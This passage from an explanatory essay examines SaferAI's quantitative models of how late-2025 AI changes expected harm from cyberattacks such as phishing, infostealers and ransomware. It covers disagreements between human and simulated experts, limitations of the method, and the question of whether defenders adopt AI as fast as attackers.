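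This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for a single scenario, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary on LessWrong. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different specialists and answer the same kinds of question. They then drew many random values from the estimates to get a range of possible losses for each scenario.

AI at the level of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI might slow capable attackers down or mislead them. But Murray and colleagues also blame a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. The two reductions are therefore poor evidence that AI makes skilled attackers less dangerous.

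Expected harm was considerably higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Models have since saturated Cybench, one of the two benchmarks.

### What the models imply about low-skilled attackers

Three scenarios involve attackers with little skill or money.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated effect of late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing, then altering an invoice so that the payment goes to the attacker | The largest proportional rise in harm of all nine scenarios |
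| One to three people with about $10,000 | Buying stolen passwords, copying data and demanding money | Many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Phishing to install infostealers, then selling the stolen logins | More harm and a better chance of success |

The number of attacks rose most in the first two scenarios. The stolen-password result partly supports the objection that AI adds little to simple attacks. AI barely improves the chance of success for someone who can buy a working login, so it adds harm mainly by increasing the number of attacks.

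The amateur phishing result is probably the least reliable of the three, although it looks like strong support for premise 3. Neither benchmark measures deception, so the simulated experts had to infer how well AI would help someone fool an accounts department from its performance on puzzles and software flaws. They reasoned that AI was already good at researching people and writing personalised emails. That is plausible, but phishing's share of breaches in Verizon's data did not grow in the latest year. AISI has built tasks that imitate the steps of real frauds, and those tasks would be a better basis for such estimates.

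Murray and colleagues found no clear link between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them, apart from the large effect on amateur phishing. No single factor drove the increase in harm across the scenarios. In the ransomware scenarios, AI led more gangs to attack small companies but hardly any more to attack large ones. If that is right, AI mostly adds victims with modest losses. This weakens premise 4, because total losses seem to depend heavily on a few disasters. However, only simulated experts estimated the effect on large companies.

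In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected far more harm than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups gave similar estimates of the chance that each step would succeed, but the simulated experts gave much lower estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack. SaferAI's figures for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. The human experts could also be wrong. They disagreed widely about quantities, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

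Much of their disagreement was about what keeps people out of ransomware. Each gang in the example collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, which leaves about $150,000 per member after costs. Murray and colleagues compare this with a salary of about $30,000 for a security professional in Russia. If ransomware pays so well, something must stop more people from doing it. Some of the experts thought the main obstacle was getting accepted by a ransomware service, since LockBit, once the largest, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Victims also have less reason to take an unknown gang's threats seriously. Others thought newcomers could manage without a service by using old ransomware code that anyone can download.

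AI could add many attackers if a lack of skill is what keeps people from becoming attackers, but far fewer if the obstacle is trust, reputation or fear of arrest. RAND's trial shows that skill was one obstacle in 2025, but it couldn't measure the others.

The experts also disagreed about whether gangs would attack more often. AI could do much of the slow technical work, but more attacks would mean more chances of getting caught. The simulated experts gave similar reasons for caution, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of extra harm in any scenario. This estimate may already be out of date, because the example assumes that a ten-person gang makes 200 attempts a year, while the PaperCut attacker got into almost twice as many organisations in two days. Few of those break-ins led to full control, though, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in serious attacks.

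A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* raised the more basic problem that the factors depend on one another. If AI makes an attack very profitable, the number of attempts may rise sharply, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. The commenter would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that estimating the factors separately shows where the risk comes from, but it agreed that its models treat the factors as independent. It also said that its reliance on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation.

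Both approaches have merit, but the commenter's objection is serious for anyone who wants a total. In the invented example, ignoring the limit on profitable attacks raised the total from $60 million to $150 million.

The models also handle rare disasters poorly. Murray and colleagues expect that estimating the worst cases separately would make the results more accurate, but past incidents may offer little guidance. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe of catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

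SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents, and it advises against using their exact numbers for decisions. For now, the models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

### Defenders' use of AI

Defenders can reduce every factor in the formula. Faster patching lowers the chance of success, good backups lower the damage, and arrests lower the number of attackers. If AI raised the chance of getting in from 0.5 to 0.9 in the invented example, defenders could cancel the increase by cutting the chance of spreading from 0.2 to about 0.11. If AI instead tripled the number of criminals, defenders would have to cut the overall chance of success from 5% to about 1.7%.

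SaferAI's models leave out these gains and hold defences constant, which raises their estimates of harm. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. SaferAI's summary gives small operators of critical infrastructure as an example of defenders who will probably be slow to adopt it.

There is little sign so far that AI has made patching faster. In Verizon's data, organisations took longer to fix known exploited flaws in 2025 than in 2024. They also had more of them to fix, so AI may have helped some organisations without reversing the trend. The figures also predate the most capable models.

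Finding flaws faster protects customers only if they install the fixes. Each fix also gives attackers clues to the flaw, and AI makes those clues much easier to use. If AI helps software makers publish fixes faster than their customers can install them, the slowest customers could end up worse off. The commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* listed this among the possible effects that the models leave out, along with the benefit to companies that use AI to find flaws in their own software.

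According to the Frontier Model Forum, many AI developers' safety frameworks try to anticipate abilities that would give attackers an advantage over defenders. But an average across all defenders can hide a lot of harm. Suppose AI helps 90% of companies cut an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 1%, while the other 10% stay at 5%. If criminals choose targets at random, the yearly harm in the example falls from $50 million to $14 million. If they can identify and attack only the weak companies, it stays at $50 million.

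Criminals can often find weak companies by scanning the internet for unpatched firewalls or exposed login pages. These scans give attackers the kind of visible sign that Herley thought they usually lacked, but don't show whether a company will pay.
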